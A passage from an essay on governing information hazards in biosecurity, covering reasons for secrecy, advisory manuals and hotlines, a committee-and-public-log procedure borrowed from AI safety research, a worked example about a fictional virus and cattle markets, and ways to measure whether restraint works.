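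Lewis also worries that newcomers can damage credibility even when they discuss a subject that reveals nothing dangerous, such as better oversight of dual-use research. Others also give reasons for restraint besides the danger of the information. One of the experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours says governments usually avoid accusing other countries of having biological weapons programmes because they want to work with those countries later. In a comment on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, the head of biosecurity grants at the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving says the organisation could be much more open by overcoming obstacles unrelated to information hazards, including the time that writing takes, relationships with donors, and public relations.

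Such motives explain much of the silence but do not always justify it. Spiracular, who had complained about interrupted conversations, replied to Lewis that a mature, bureaucratic field is not necessarily a competent one. An auditor should record the real reason for each restriction, because the remedy depends on the reason. If a group has labelled ten subjects information hazards and six turn out to be only embarrassing or diplomatically awkward, members can at least discuss openly whether to stay quiet about those six.

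### Manuals and hotlines

A written manual lets newcomers read the limits instead of guessing them. The guidance by Bakerlee and Alexanian is the main example in this field. In a comment on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, Alexanian explains why others might disagree with it. Some people want firm policies instead of advice on how to step in. Very cautious critics may consider the manual an attention hazard, because it tells readers there is dangerous information to find. Less cautious critics may think it encourages deference and secrecy.

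According to the post, the manual was meant for reading groups and doesn't cover blogs, shared documents or conversations with AI models. A community could fill such gaps by adding an entry whenever two people ask the same question.

The post also proposes a hotline, a trusted person whom newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something is an information hazard and where they may discuss it. The contact form that comes with the manual is already somewhat similar, but it goes to Bakerlee, whom a commenter identifies as a biosecurity staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Newcomers may hesitate to admit a mistake to someone whose employer could fund their next project. The form accepts anonymous messages, and the manual also lists other contacts, including Alexanian, who, according to the manual, does not make grants in the field.

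A hotline can also fail because too few people use it. Atanda and colleagues cite an argument that the American government's biosecurity advisory board was supposed to give scientists on-call help with difficult experiments. People rarely consulted it, and it stopped offering such help after the bird flu dispute of 2012. A community should therefore count the questions its hotline receives and track how long callers wait. It could also ask a second adviser to answer a sample of the questions independently, so that one adviser's caution does not set the limits for everyone.

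### Named committees and a public log

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a more formal procedure for AI safety research, where people could use "infohazards" as an excuse to hide evidence selectively.

At least three people decide on each restriction: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They complete and sign a form with five parts:

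- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do
- whether cuts or controlled access would reduce the danger
- how much they will release
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

A public log records the kind of material the committee withheld, the level of restriction, the review date and the members' names. Anyone may challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

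Navaie's review date would suit biology better than the usual practice in computer security, because it only requires the committee to reconsider. In computer security, according to *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), people may keep a flaw quiet for about 90 days while the maker fixes it and then publish the details. In biology a defence may take years, so a fixed deadline could force a release before anyone is ready.

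Biology already has some experience with naming reviewers. In 2025 NIH announced that from June it would publish the names and roles of all members of the institutional biosafety committees registered with it, and that it expected institutions to post the committees' minutes. UCLA (2025) explains that institutions can remove sensitive or proprietary information from the minutes, but not the lead researcher's name.

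Reviews at a higher level are less open. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the federal health department does not always tell the public key facts about how it reviews the risks of pathogen research. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department disclose the composition and expertise of its reviewers for the most dangerous projects, but it had not done so by December 2025.

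Some parts of Navaie's procedure would need changes for biology. A log entry saying that a company withheld "attack prompts" reveals very little, but one saying that a laboratory withheld "mutations that defeat the Velm vaccine" shows potential attackers what to look for and where. A biological log should therefore use broad categories. Its keepers could publish entries once a year to make them harder to match to particular papers, and could name a standing committee instead of the people who know a particular secret.

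Navaie treats an incomplete form as a reason to refuse the restriction. That pushes people to justify secrecy, but in biology slow paperwork could then lead to an irreversible release. A safer rule would withhold the material for, say, two weeks while the committee finishes the form, and allow only one extension.

The procedure also takes time, and each additional reviewer could leak the secret. Navaie describes the proposal as not yet validated. The paper's trial on eight published AI studies tested a scoring system for research practices, not whether committees make better decisions about secrecy.

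### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a network of veterinary researchers builds a computer model that ranks 40 cattle markets by how quickly the fictional Velm virus would spread from each. One member wants to publish the ranking, but another objects that it would show a malicious person where to sell infected cattle.

The network convenes a committee of three, which estimates that the chance of a deliberate outbreak is one in 1,000 each year and that the published ranking would add $100 million to the damage. Publication would therefore add an average of $100,000 in damage a year. The committee puts the chance of a natural outbreak at one in 50 each year, and expects extra checks at the riskiest markets to prevent $50 million in damage if one occurs. Using the ranking would therefore prevent an average of $1 million in damage a year.

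Market vets would carry out the checks, so the committee thinks telling them privately would achieve 95% of the benefit. Publication would add the other 5%, or $50,000 a year, which is half its expected cost. The committee gives the ranking to the vets, publishes the general finding that a few markets matter most, and schedules a review in twelve months. The log records that the network has withheld detailed results from a livestock study and that approved veterinary staff can see them.

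A farmers' union reads the log and appeals. Farmers could isolate new cattle from the riskiest markets for two weeks, but they don't know which markets those are, and isolating every animal they buy would be too expensive. A second committee, with two new members, concludes that private sharing misses 20% of the benefit instead of 5%. Publication would then add $200,000 in benefit a year, twice its expected cost, so the committee releases the ranking.

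The figures are guesses, and a cautious committee might want a wider margin before doing something it cannot undo. But the procedure let the union correct a mistake about who needed the information. Without an appeal, the committee would still have had to reconsider at the review date a year later. If the first objection had settled the matter informally, the ranking might have stayed on one researcher's computer without the farmers ever knowing it existed.

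### Why success is hard to measure

A prevented attack leaves no record, and attacks are so rare that their absence proves little. Suppose a country would suffer one biological attack every 50 years on average without restraint, and one every 100 years with it. The chance of 20 years without an attack is about 67% without restraint and 82% with it. So 20 years without an attack is only about 1.2 times as likely with restraint, even though restraint halves the average rate of attacks.

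Individual disclosures are also hard to judge. In 2006 *The Guardian* ordered part of the smallpox genome from a DNA company and had it delivered to a residential address. The story exposed weak screening, but malicious people may also have learned of the weakness from it. Eighteen years later, Bakerlee and Alexanian were still not certain, writing that the disclosure had "probably" done more good than harm.

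A community can still measure some of the things that good restraint should produce.

| What to check | How to check it | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' understanding | After three months, ask them what problem the field is trying to solve and which details they should not share | They cannot say, or they avoid harmless subjects |
| Consistency | Give several reviewers the same ten invented cases separately | They often disagree |
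| Old restrictions | Have an outsider re-examine a random sample | Many no longer have a good reason |
| Defenders' access | Record requests, refusals and waiting times | People who could reduce the danger cannot get the details |
| Time gained | Record when withheld information appears elsewhere | Most of it appears within a few months |

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If an outsider examines 20 of a group's 200 restrictions and finds eight unjustified, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. That is still enough to show the group has a problem. The outsider should choose the sample at random, because a group that selects its own cases will tend to pick those it can defend. Similarly, Navaie recommends random checks of research materials because people can learn to satisfy a checklist without changing what they do.

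An audit of this kind is more likely to find too much restraint than too little. Newcomers can report their frustration in a survey, but nobody will report abandoning an attack because a paper left out a method. A community that acted only on complaints would therefore keep loosening its rules. To correct for this, the outsider should also examine a random sample of what the group published and privately report any detail it should have withheld.
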